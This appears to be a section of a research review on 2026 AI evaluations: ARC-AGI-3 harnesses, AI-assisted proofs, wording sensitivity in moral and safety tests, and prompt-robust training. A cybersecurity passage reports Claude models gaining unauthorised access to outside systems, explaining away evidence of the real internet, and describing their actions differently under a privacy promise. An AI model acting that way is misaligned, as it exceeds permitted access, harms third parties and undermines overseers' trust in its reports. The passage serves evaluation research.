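| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports on results that the foundation released on December 4. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, but Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard harness.

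ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detail on the September result, reporting that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the pieces.

Under the standard harness, more reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 38.6% at the medium setting to 62.7% at the maximum. The maximum setting also cost less, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because the model needed fewer moves. With the provider adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium up. Longer reasoning may have partly made up for lost memory, but scores with the adapter were so close to 100% that any other benefit would be hard to detect.

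### What models forgot between moves

OpenAI investigated the official harness after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the history can hold at most 42 frames if each cell takes one character. One level of a public game takes about 50 actions, so a model could lose the start of a level before it reached the end.

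OpenAI changed two settings. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history, and compaction summarises a history that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only about a sixth as much text. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. (Its official 7.8% is for secret games, so the comparison with 38.3% would exaggerate the gain.)

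These results cast doubt on how well the earlier scores measured reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often noticed what a key did but failed to build a plan around it. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen both rotation and dipping by its sixth move but never combined them.

The models also learned little from winning a level. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 moves while working from the incorrect hypothesis that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

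A player that forgets its reasoning after every move would be expected to fail in both of these ways. The foundation also found a third kind of failure, which points more directly to the training data. The models mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger, Breakout or other well-known games, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. OpenAI's older o-series models made a similar mistake when a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle.

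Poor memory may have made this problem worse. GPT-5.5 mistook a single game for Tetris, then Frogger, then Pong, perhaps because it had to identify the game afresh at each turn. But OpenAI tested the new settings on GPT-5.6 Sol, so its results do not show how much those settings would have helped the weaker models from the spring. Even with better memory, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person, so forgetting explains much, but not all, of its difficulty.

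### The dispute over harnesses

According to The Decoder, the foundation defended its official scores by arguing that a standard setup makes comparisons between companies fair. OpenAI objected that this setup differs from the one its models are trained and used in. A standard setup is not entirely neutral if some models depend on keeping their reasoning and others don't. Since September, the foundation has reported both kinds of score.

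The score with retained reasoning is more useful for judging whether models can handle unfamiliar tasks, because keeping its earlier reasoning gives a model no information about a new game. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports outside researchers' warnings that GPT-6 Astra's records relied on "heavy prompt optimization". That criticism doesn't apply to the provider adapter as the foundation describes it, since the adapter preserves the model's own work and adds no strategy.

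Other harnesses do add a strategy. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything they had observed, and use it to plan their moves. With the same weights in all three cases, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games this way, 13% under the official harness, and 38% with OpenAI's two settings.

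Part of that gain came from reruns. When a game's score was below 80%, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with more reasoning and kept the better result. The public games are also easier than the secret ones, and anyone who builds a harness can study them first.

The foundation tested how well such harnesses carry over to new games. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on all the public games, most of which the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

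The *ARC-AGI-3* paper presents this as evidence that gains on known games do not transfer to unknown ones. But neither tr87 nor bp35 is among the three games it says the harness builders targeted. Unless the variant of tr87 closely resembled one of those three, the harness transferred very well to one new game and not at all to another. The result does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and control the game, because the harness did not change the model.

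The Duke harness mainly helped with memory, by letting the model search its past moves with code. According to Faisal, this kind of approach won the foundation's best-paper prize in December. It is more general than a strategy for particular games, which may be why it worked on some games its designers had not seen.

### Better reasoning or practice on similar games

Scores under the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 81.2%. Differences between harnesses cannot explain this rise, so the models must have improved, either because they reason better in general or because their developers trained them on similar games.

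The foundation favored the first explanation for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the foundation credited the model's score to stronger logical reasoning, which allowed better exploration and planning. Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before. It also solved five games that no model had solved, four of them at or above human level.

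A team in the foundation's open competition reached a similar conclusion about its own system, which ran a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. According to ARC Prize, the team attributed its gains to better base models and the ability to process images, and found that hand-crafted tools hurt performance. This supports the view that the models improved, but the newer base models may have had more training on games.

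Developers can prepare a model for a secret test without seeing its questions. They can have a model invent many similar tasks, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then train it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of examples, until most of the test's tasks are close to something in the training data. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, its earlier collections of colored-grid puzzles.

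Its evidence includes a case in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colors in its reasoning, although the foundation's prompt did not name the benchmark or explain which number stood for which color. The puzzles were evidently well represented in the model's training data, but this does not show how much they raised its score.

Unlike earlier models, Opus 5 was developed after ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder therefore considers targeted training plausible, but notes that Anthropic has not explained the gain. The timing is only weak evidence, because the foundation had already released three preview games in July 2025.

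A better test is Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, although it was well ahead of Anthropic's Fable models on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 also improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

Opus 5 performed unevenly across Witness games. In one with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on data from the same genre, though the Witness results cannot show what data Anthropic used.

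The scoring rule could also explain the difference. On ARC-AGI-3, a model that halves its number of actions quadruples its score, as long as it still takes more actions than the human baseline. The same improvement could produce a smaller gain on a benchmark with a different rule. The low score on one unfamiliar game could also be partly due to chance.

Practice can also improve reasoning. Varied practice can teach a model to try each key, record what changes and test a guess about the goal before committing to it, which would help in a game with new rules. Liang and colleagues' small model likewise learned to recombine operations after practising them in many different orders. Memorised solutions cannot easily explain GPT-6 Astra's speed on secret games with different mechanics. However, the Witness results for Opus 5 suggest that some of its improvement was specific to familiar kinds of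 game.

The competition results add to the evidence that targeted work raises scores. On the secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen's winning system used open models and had no internet access, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Teams built these systems for the benchmark, so the scores are better evidence of how well people can prepare a system for a known kind of puzzle than of how it would handle an unknown one.

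### Proofs of open problems

In 2026, AI helped solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. OpenAI produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move under an outside force.

Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) reports that AI solved two more important mathematical problems. Claude proved Valiant's conjecture, a central problem from 1979 about the difficulty of algebraic calculations. Researchers at Google and the University of Illinois used Gemini 4 Carbon to prove the three-dimensional case of Hugo Hadwiger's 1957 conjecture. This case states that any solid convex body can be covered by eight smaller copies of itself. A cube needs all eight, because a smaller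 cube facing the same way can cover only one of its corners.

Gemini found the Hadwiger proof with minimal human involvement. It used an equivalent version of the problem, which asks how many directions of light are needed to illuminate the whole surface. A second system based on the same model then translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

As with the open problem that an OpenAI model solved in May, there was no existing proof to copy, but the training data probably contained the definitions, many partial results and the methods mathematicians use on related problems. For example, the Hadwiger researchers switched from covering to illumination, which was a known way to restate the problem.

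The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had argued in April that models can automate a field if they know enough about it and its answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions, so the proofs are strong evidence that models can solve problems without known solutions, but much weaker evidence that they can handle an unfamiliar kind of task. The proofs are also single successes, like the solved historical ciphers, and do not show how often the models fail on comparable problems.

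The argument about knowledge is hard to test because, after any success, one can say that the training data must have covered the field well enough. To test it, researchers would need to measure coverage first and then predict which problems a model will solve. They can do this only when they know what is in the training data.

Alexei Khokhlov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, believes that AI solves problems people have posed but has not yet shown that it can formulate scientific problems itself, according to Nakanune.ru. It is harder to check whether a question is worthwhile than whether a proof is correct, so it is also harder to train a model to choose worthwhile questions.

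### Research without a known method

Results are less favorable for research on AI training. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers, which the models had not seen. The models fell well short. Such a test is hard to repeat fairly, because later models may have been trained on the published method.

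The models do poorly even though they are familiar with machine learning and experiments can measure whether an idea works. But each experiment takes time and money, and its result may not show why an idea failed or what to try next. A proof checker, by contrast, can reject a specific wrong step at once.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The way developers train reasoning models makes such a gap plausible. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs an automatic way to check answers, and so does any system that tries many answers and keeps the one that works. Without such a check, developers have less to train on and users cannot easily pick out the best attempt.

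The results on proofs, games and research fit this view but do not establish that the gap is growing. Epoch AI's test covers only one research problem. To measure a trend, researchers would need to give successive models new open-ended problems of similar difficulty and judge the results the same way each time.

The distinction is also a matter of degree. An ARC-AGI-3 game shows when the player has finished a level but gives no instructions for finishing it. The result of inventing a training method can be measured too, but there are far more possible approaches. In many other tasks, such as choosing a research question, even experts may disagree about whether an answer is good.

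### New problems and unfamiliar tasks

A problem can be out-of-distribution for a model even if people find it easy, and an unsolved problem is not always out-of-distribution. The table compares some of these tests by how difficult they are for people and whether they are out-of-distribution for models. The last column is an estimate because the training data are secret.

| Task | Had people solved it? | How familiar was this kind of task to the model? |
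|---|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis | No | Very familiar |
| A secret ARC-AGI-3 game in March | Yes | Probably unfamiliar |
| The same game in December | Yes | Probably more familiar |
| Epoch AI's training method | Yes, but the models had not seen it | Familiar |

A model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle with a simple but unfamiliar game. In March, models did badly on games that untrained people could finish in minutes, probably partly because the games did not match their training. Epoch AI's test posed nearly the opposite difficulty, since its subject was familiar but the models could not find a good enough idea.

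A game can also be new to a model even when its genre is familiar. The foundation has not disclosed its secret games, so a model tested in December had probably never seen the one it was given. But by then its developers could have trained it on thousands of games with the same kind of grid, keys and hidden rules. The game would still fairly test whether the model can work out new rules, but no longer whether it can handle an unfamiliar kind of task.

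Changing the kind of task as well as the questions can keep a benchmark unfamiliar. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Its first results will be the most informative about how models perform on unfamiliar tasks, because developers will have had the least opportunity to train models for it.

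## Rewording tests of moral judgement and safety behaviour

When rewording an exam question changes a model's answer, researchers can use an answer key to tell which answer is wrong. Many moral questions have no agreed answer, so if a model permits an act under one wording and forbids it under another, researchers know that it was inconsistent but not which verdict was wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore argue in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) that sensitivity to wording cannot be treated as just noise around a true answer. A model can also be consistent and wrong, for instance by approving everything. Safety tests are somewhere in between, because researchers can usually label a request as harmful or harmless before testing a model on it.

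### Consistency without an answer key

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested consistency by posing each dilemma in two versions, in which doing nothing has opposite results. In the first version of a dilemma about a badly injured deer, a friend will euthanise it only if asked, and the model must say whether to ask. In the second, the friend is about to euthanise it, and the model must say whether to stop them.

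| Ask the friend? | Stop the friend? | What happens to the deer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Dies quickly in both versions |
| No | Yes | Goes on suffering in both versions |
| No | No | Suffers in the first, dies quickly in the second |
| Yes | Yes | Dies quickly in the first, suffers in the second |

The first two rows show consistent judgements. Lee and colleagues call the third omission bias and the fourth action bias. Across 218 dilemmas, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model showed omission bias on 55% and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 6%. But Gemini also showed action bias on 23%, so it was less consistent overall (71%) than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (84%). Asking models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias, but sometimes shifted them towards action bias.

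The researchers chose these dilemmas because they divide moral theories. Average omission bias across the eight models was about 30% on them, compared with 17% on a random sample of all the researchers' dilemmas. The test is also not entirely neutral about ethics. Someone who believes that doing harm is worse than allowing it might refuse both to order the deer's death and to interfere, without seeing a contradiction.

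Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decide who was at fault in 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather described in a post, altered 7.5% of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute most of this to run-to-run noise, since the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of unedited posts. But that range counts any disagreement among three runs, so it overstates the chance that one new run will differ. GPT-4.1 changed 7.3% of its verdicts after trivial edits but gave inconsistent verdicts on only 3.9% of unedited posts, so the edits probably had a small effect on it.

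Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. This may be more than a rewording, because readers may reasonably trust someone's account of their own quarrel less than a neutral report. Verdicts that change with the instructions are harder to justify. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts, and moving the same instructions to a separate system message changed 22.5%.

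Four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in a related test. Some of those verdicts would also have changed if the researchers had repeated the same prompt. The models rechecked their conclusions most often on the disputes where their verdicts were least stable, probably because those disputes were the most ambiguous.

### Instant and thinking modes

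*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five newer models with thinking on and off. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times in each mode, giving 2,963 usable responses. Only part of this set tests rewording. Ten scenarios came in two paraphrases, and another ten came in three versions that changed a detail such as a person's race, religion, age or criminal record. The table shows how many of the ten pairs received the same verdict for both paraphrases, and how many of the ten triplets received differing verdicts.

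| Model | Same verdict, instant | Same verdict, thinking | Differing verdicts, instant | Differing verdicts, thinking | Average thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 532 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 2,639 |

Paraphrase consistency was therefore between 0.90 and 1.00 in every case. The models Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested looked less stable partly because they chose among several ways to assign blame, while those Madur tested gave a yes-or-no verdict.

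Demographic changes had a larger effect in instant mode, and Madur concludes that thinking substantially reduced it, but the whole reduction comes from four triplets, two of them DeepSeek's. A triplet is also more likely to contain a disagreement than a pair. If each verdict is yes with probability q, two verdicts differ with probability 2q(1 − q), and three are not all the same with probability 3q(1 − q), which is 1.5 times as high.

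In instant mode, the five models together gave inconsistent judgements on 2 of 50 pairs. If demographic details mattered no more than paraphrasing, one would expect about 3 inconsistent judgements in 50 triplets, but there were 9. With thinking on, the models were inconsistent on 4 pairs, so one would expect 6 inconsistent triplets, and there were 5. In these small samples, the demographic effect appears only in instant mode. However, the pairs and triplets use different scenarios, and the 50 results in each set are not independent because all five models judged the same scenarios.

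A changed verdict can be reasonable here too, because a criminal record may be relevant to some decisions, though race usually isn't. Madur's measure also doesn't show which group received the harsher verdict.

Thinking changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini and on 6% to 9% for the others. Claude's 33 tokens of thinking are only a sentence or two, and Gemini's instant mode still allowed minimal thinking, so neither model's result is much evidence about extended reasoning.

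Madur also found that thinking brought the models closer to agreement on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed in instant mode. On average, the number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Some of this rise is probably a selection effect, because scenarios chosen for disagreement tend to show less of it in any second test. With thinking on, the models disagreed on four of the 79 scenarios where they had all agreed in instant mode.

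### Rewording alignment evaluations

Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by being honest when a lie would be convenient. A small project in mid-2026 tested how much the results depend on wording. In five days, the researchers ran 14 models on MASK, which tests honesty; APE, which tests willingness to persuade people of harmful things; and their own test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each prompt, with changes ranging from typos and formatting to tone and framing.

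Larger models were not generally less sensitive to rewording, and deeper changes did not generally have larger effects, although the researchers had expected both. In the sycophancy test, rewording changed almost every model's score by more than repeating the original prompt did. The evidence was weaker on the other two tests, and a variation that made one model behave worse often made another behave better.

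Presenting a situation as hypothetical increased sycophancy, and this was the only consistent effect. More capable models were less affected, although a few weak Llama models account for much of that trend. With 26 variations and three tests, about four of the 78 combinations would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. A hypothetical framing may also change the meaning, since going along with an imagined claim is different from endorsing a real one.

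The project was too small to establish that wording has no consistent direction of effect. It used only two original prompts each for MASK and APE, and each model answered every variation of a prompt four times. Each model therefore gave eight answers per type of variation across the two prompts, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 18 points. Many scores were close to 0 or 1, which left little room for movement in one direction. The models that judged the responses may also have introduced scoring errors.

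Small effects can matter a great deal in safety testing. Suppose a developer runs a test 100 times and fails the model if it shows a dangerous behaviour even once. If the behaviour occurs in 0.5% of runs with one wording and 2% with another, the model has a 61% chance of passing with the first wording (0.995^100) and a 13% chance with the second (0.98^100). The same 1.5-point difference would hardly be noticeable in an accuracy score.

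The verdict is unreliable even with a fixed wording, because the model would fail 39% of the time with the first wording. The developer would need roughly 860 runs of each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two failure rates.

### Thinking before a safety decision

Thinking might let a model reconsider a request that it first misjudged because of the wording. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found little sign of this in four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They recorded whether each model refused 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones, many of which look suspicious.

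The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would refuse a request, using the model's hidden state at the first token of its thinking. Given one request that the model would refuse and one that it would answer, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The word the model had just written was almost useless for prediction, so the information came from how the model had processed the prompt.

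Many requests are obvious, so an early prediction does not prove that thinking is useless. Ri and colleagues therefore cut chains of thought short at various points and sampled eight final responses from each cut. They scored disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. After the first 20% of the thinking, the average was already below 0.2 for every model. The score is 0.19 when 95% of responses agree. But the average would be similar if responses were unanimous at four fifths of the cuts and almost evenly split at the rest, so some decisions may remain open for longer.

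Switching thinking on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests. The changes didn't make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Three models became more willing to answer both kinds, and GPT-OSS became more likely to refuse both.

Reasoning text can suggest more deliberation than takes place. Between 15% and 34% of the chains of thought switched at least once between favouring refusal and favouring an answer. About three quarters of these switches came when at least 95% of sampled responses already had the same outcome. The few switches that had a measurable effect nearly always pushed the outcome in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation occurs, but rarely.

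Reasoning therefore does not reliably correct a bad first reading, at least in these models. If a harmless question contains alarming words and the model initially treats it as dangerous, more thinking will usually end in the same refusal. Adding a short safety reminder at the start of the thinking did change behaviour, but it reduced one kind of error while increasing another. For a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, it cut compliance with harmful requests from 71% to 31% and raised refusals of harmless ones from 21% to 49%.

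Ri and colleagues did not compare different wordings of the same request, so the effect of thinking on prompt sensitivity is still an inference. Larger models may also deliberate more. Earlier studies they cite found that answers to easy reasoning problems can also be predicted early, but that answers to hard ones are much less predictable at that stage.

Reasoning had a more favourable effect in *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026). Models chose between an honest and a deceptive option in dilemmas where honesty had a downside, such as losing a raise by giving a colleague credit. They recommended honesty more often after reasoning, and generally more often still after longer reasoning. This is compatible with Ri and colleagues' results, because their study measured how well models could tell two kinds of request apart rather than which of two options they preferred.

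Paraphrasing a dilemma reversed deceptive recommendations far more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues propose that this happens because deception occupies smaller, less stable regions of a model's internal states. The models also favoured honesty about 80% of the time even without reasoning, which explains part of the asymmetry more simply. If every dilemma had an 80% chance of an honest answer, a new attempt would reverse 80% of deceptive answers and only 20% of honest ones. Repeating the same prompt also reversed mostly deceptive answers, so paraphrasing was not the only cause.

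### A case from cybersecurity testing

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how four Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The prompts presented a fictional scenario and said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly explained away signs that it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed each piece of output on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the original clearly identified the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original had to raise the matter itself. But the original attributed the output to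 the simulation in 72% of cases, so a failure to comment doesn't explain the gap.

Anthropic also edited the record of the incident and let the model continue from there. At one point, more realistic details raised the share of continuations that acknowledged the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet reliably stopped the original plan. Even then, in 22% of continuations, the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

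The wording of follow-up questions affected how the model described its own actions. It often answered a general question about what was going on differently from a direct question about the internet. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when the question included a promise to keep the reply private.

We cannot tell from these incidents how much the original wording contributed. All the prompts said there was no internet access, so there is no comparison with a prompt that left this out. The statement was also false, so any effect it had may not have come from phrasing alone. Each run lasted 10 hours or more, and the models' own earlier actions seem to have led them to continue. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of continuations when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The situation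 may also have been unfamiliar, and Anthropic had never tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality.

To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers would need to run the same exercise many times from the beginning, with and without the claim that it is simulated, on a network with no outside connection. Anthropic has since built simulated versions of the incidents, and newer models took harmful actions in them less often than Mythos 5 did. But a model that concludes it is in a simulation is correct in these versions, so its behaviour may not show what it would do on the real internet.

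## Whether scale or further training closes the gaps

Developers can try to remove both limits by training models on more wordings and more kinds of task. A model trained this way may learn only to handle the cases it has practised, or it may learn a rule that also works for cases it has never seen. If it has practised ten wordings of an instruction, only a test with an eleventh can show which it learned. Outsiders can't retrain the leading models, so most of the evidence comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

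### Training on many wordings

The simplest way to make a model less sensitive to wording is to train it on several wordings of each example. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Frederic Sadrieh compared several versions of this method on Llama and Qwen base models. The training data came from 48 datasets, with about five wordings per dataset. The main test used 11 other datasets, with tasks and wordings that were absent from the training data.

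During training, each wording of an example produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would make the correct answer more probable. Training normally averages these lists. If three wordings would change one weight by +5, +3 and −2, the average is +2. Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest changes in each list, picks the direction with the larger total for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. Here it would average +5 and +3 to get +4.

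For 57% of the weights in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, at least two of the five wordings led to changes in opposite directions. If the directions were random, this would happen for about 94% of the weights (1 − 2 × 0.5⁵). Averaging the changes still reduced their size by about a fifth.

Each answer is scored from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches the correct text. To measure sensitivity, Sadrieh took the examples that a model could answer in at least one wording and calculated the variance of each example's score across wordings. The table compares Prompt-TIES with ordinary training on a random mix of wordings.

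| Model | Score, mixed wordings | Score, Prompt-TIES | Variance, mixed wordings | Variance, Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 54.8 | 54.1 | 0.124 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 52.2 | 50.0 | 0.114 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 59.9 | 55.0 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65.8 | 64.3 | 0.031 | 0.026 |

Prompt-TIES cut the variance of the two small models by about half but did little for the larger ones. The difference may come from the training method rather than size. To save computation, Sadrieh trained the larger models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and suspects that this made the gradients harder to merge.

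Even in the small models, the gap between the best and worst wordings of a task hardly changed. For the small Llama model, it was 31 points with mixed wordings and 29 with Prompt-TIES. The improvement also depended on the scoring method. When Sadrieh scored the models by which permitted answer had the highest probability, Prompt-TIES lowered the small Llama model's variance only from 0.165 to 0.151 and hardly changed the small Qwen model's. The method may therefore have steadied how the models write their answers more than which answers they favour.

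A second test used new examples of the training tasks, with the same wordings as in training. The small Llama model had a variance of 0.027 after training on mixed wordings, compared with 0.066 to 0.077 after training on a single wording. On the unfamiliar tasks, the variance was 0.114 after mixed training and 0.103 to 0.149 after single-wording training. Most of the benefit of mixing wordings therefore came from training on more of them. But the benefit of Prompt-TIES carried over to the unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that the small models had learned something more general.

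Sadrieh also tried an existing method that penalises a model for giving different outputs to different wordings of the same prompt. In the Llama models, it produced the most consistent output probabilities on tasks used in training but lost that advantage on new tasks.

Prompt-TIES stores a separate gradient for each wording, which takes several times as much memory. Training on several wordings also takes several times as many steps as training on one. A run lasted six to ten hours, on one data-centre GPU for a small model and four for a larger one. Running the trained model takes no more compute than before. None of these models learned to reason at length, so the thesis doesn't show whether the method would help a reasoning model.

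### Consistent and wrong

One question in Sadrieh's tests begins "The couple got engaged" and asks whether the more plausible effect is that they planned a wedding or took some time apart. After training on mixed wordings, the small Llama model chose the wedding, the correct answer, in three of seven wordings. After Prompt-TIES, it chose time apart in all seven, so its variance and accuracy on this question both fell to zero.

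Sadrieh examined six such questions, and consistency helped overall, with correct answers rising from 20 to 29 out of 42. But these were the questions on which the first model had been least consistent, so almost any other model would probably have looked more consistent on them.

*Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* (Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem on a larger scale, changing the numbers instead of the wording. Models solved GSM8K problems by writing short Python programs, so a computer did the arithmetic. Two versions of a problem with different numbers need the same program, so a model that understands the problem should write it both times.

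Fine-tuning on correct programs raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 83.6% to 88.2% on 1,121 original problems, and from 69.2% to 74.6% on 6,701 variants. The gap between the two sets narrowed only slightly, from 14.4 points to 13.7. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model became more consistent but not more correct, and that such models "learn to fail the same way".

Their error counts support a more favourable reading. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 937 of the original problems but failed at least one variant of 431 of them, so it solved every version of 506. It failed 184 originals but solved at least one variant of 167 of them, so it failed every version of only 17. The same calculation for the fine-tuned model gives the last column.

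| Result across all versions of a problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 506 | 777 |
| Mixed | 598 | 299 |
| All wrong | 17 | 45 |

The number of problems the model consistently failed rose, but the number it consistently solved rose by almost ten times as much. The accuracy gap does not show this because the model also improved on the original problems. These figures are approximate because the error counts exclude missed rounding, such as answering 3.2 buses instead of 4, while the accuracy on the originals treats it as wrong. Some of the remaining gap also comes from wrong answers in the key, which affect about 8% of the GSM8K variants, although Zhou and colleagues report that removing these variants made only a modest difference.

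The improvement did not extend far beyond the format used in fine-tuning. When the fine-tuned model reasoned in ordinary text instead of code, the number of problems it solved in the original but failed in some variant fell only from 611 to 584. It also showed no clear improvement when writing programs for the harder MATH problems. A model that had learned to set up the same calculation whatever the numbers should have done better in both cases.

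### Rewriting prompts and voting over wordings

Other remedies change how people use the model without changing the model itself. In calibration, a program replaces the question with a meaningless entry such as "N/A", measures which answers the model favours, and corrects for that bias. A program can also try many edits to a prompt and keep the version that works best, but someone has to repeat the search for each new task. Asking a model to tidy a prompt takes less work, but in the typing-error tests the rewriting sometimes changed the facts.

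Another problem with searching for the best wording is that, in Sadrieh's tests, it often differed from one question to the next. About 54% of the difference between a question's best and worst wordings came from particular pairings of wording and question, rather than from some wordings being better overall.

Voting avoids the need to pick one wording by having the model answer the question in several wordings and taking the most common answer. Suppose a question has two options and each of seven wordings independently has a 70% chance of producing the right one. The vote is then right about 87% of the time. But if each wording has only a 40% chance, the vote is right about 29% of the time, which is worse than using a single wording, even though voting makes answers more stable in both cases.

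Sadrieh's six questions are an example of the unfavourable case. Before Prompt-TIES, 48% of the individual answers were correct, but a vote over the seven wordings would have been right on only two of the six questions. Voting also takes seven times as much compute, which is substantial when each answer takes thousands of tokens of reasoning.

Another method is to ask the question several times in the same wording and take the most common answer. This can remove occasional errors but not those that a particular version of a problem causes every time. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority answer out of ten, the gap between original problems and variants stayed at 19.5 points for the Llama model and went from 24.7 to 24.5 for GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS could write only 2,048 tokens per answer, so part of its gap may come from answers that were cut off.

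### New abilities or better use of old ones

For unfamiliar tasks, the main dispute is whether reinforcement learning can extend a base model's abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, giving both up to several hundred attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given enough attempts.

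A made-up example shows how this can happen. A base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%, because the base model will very probably solve B at least once in 256 attempts.

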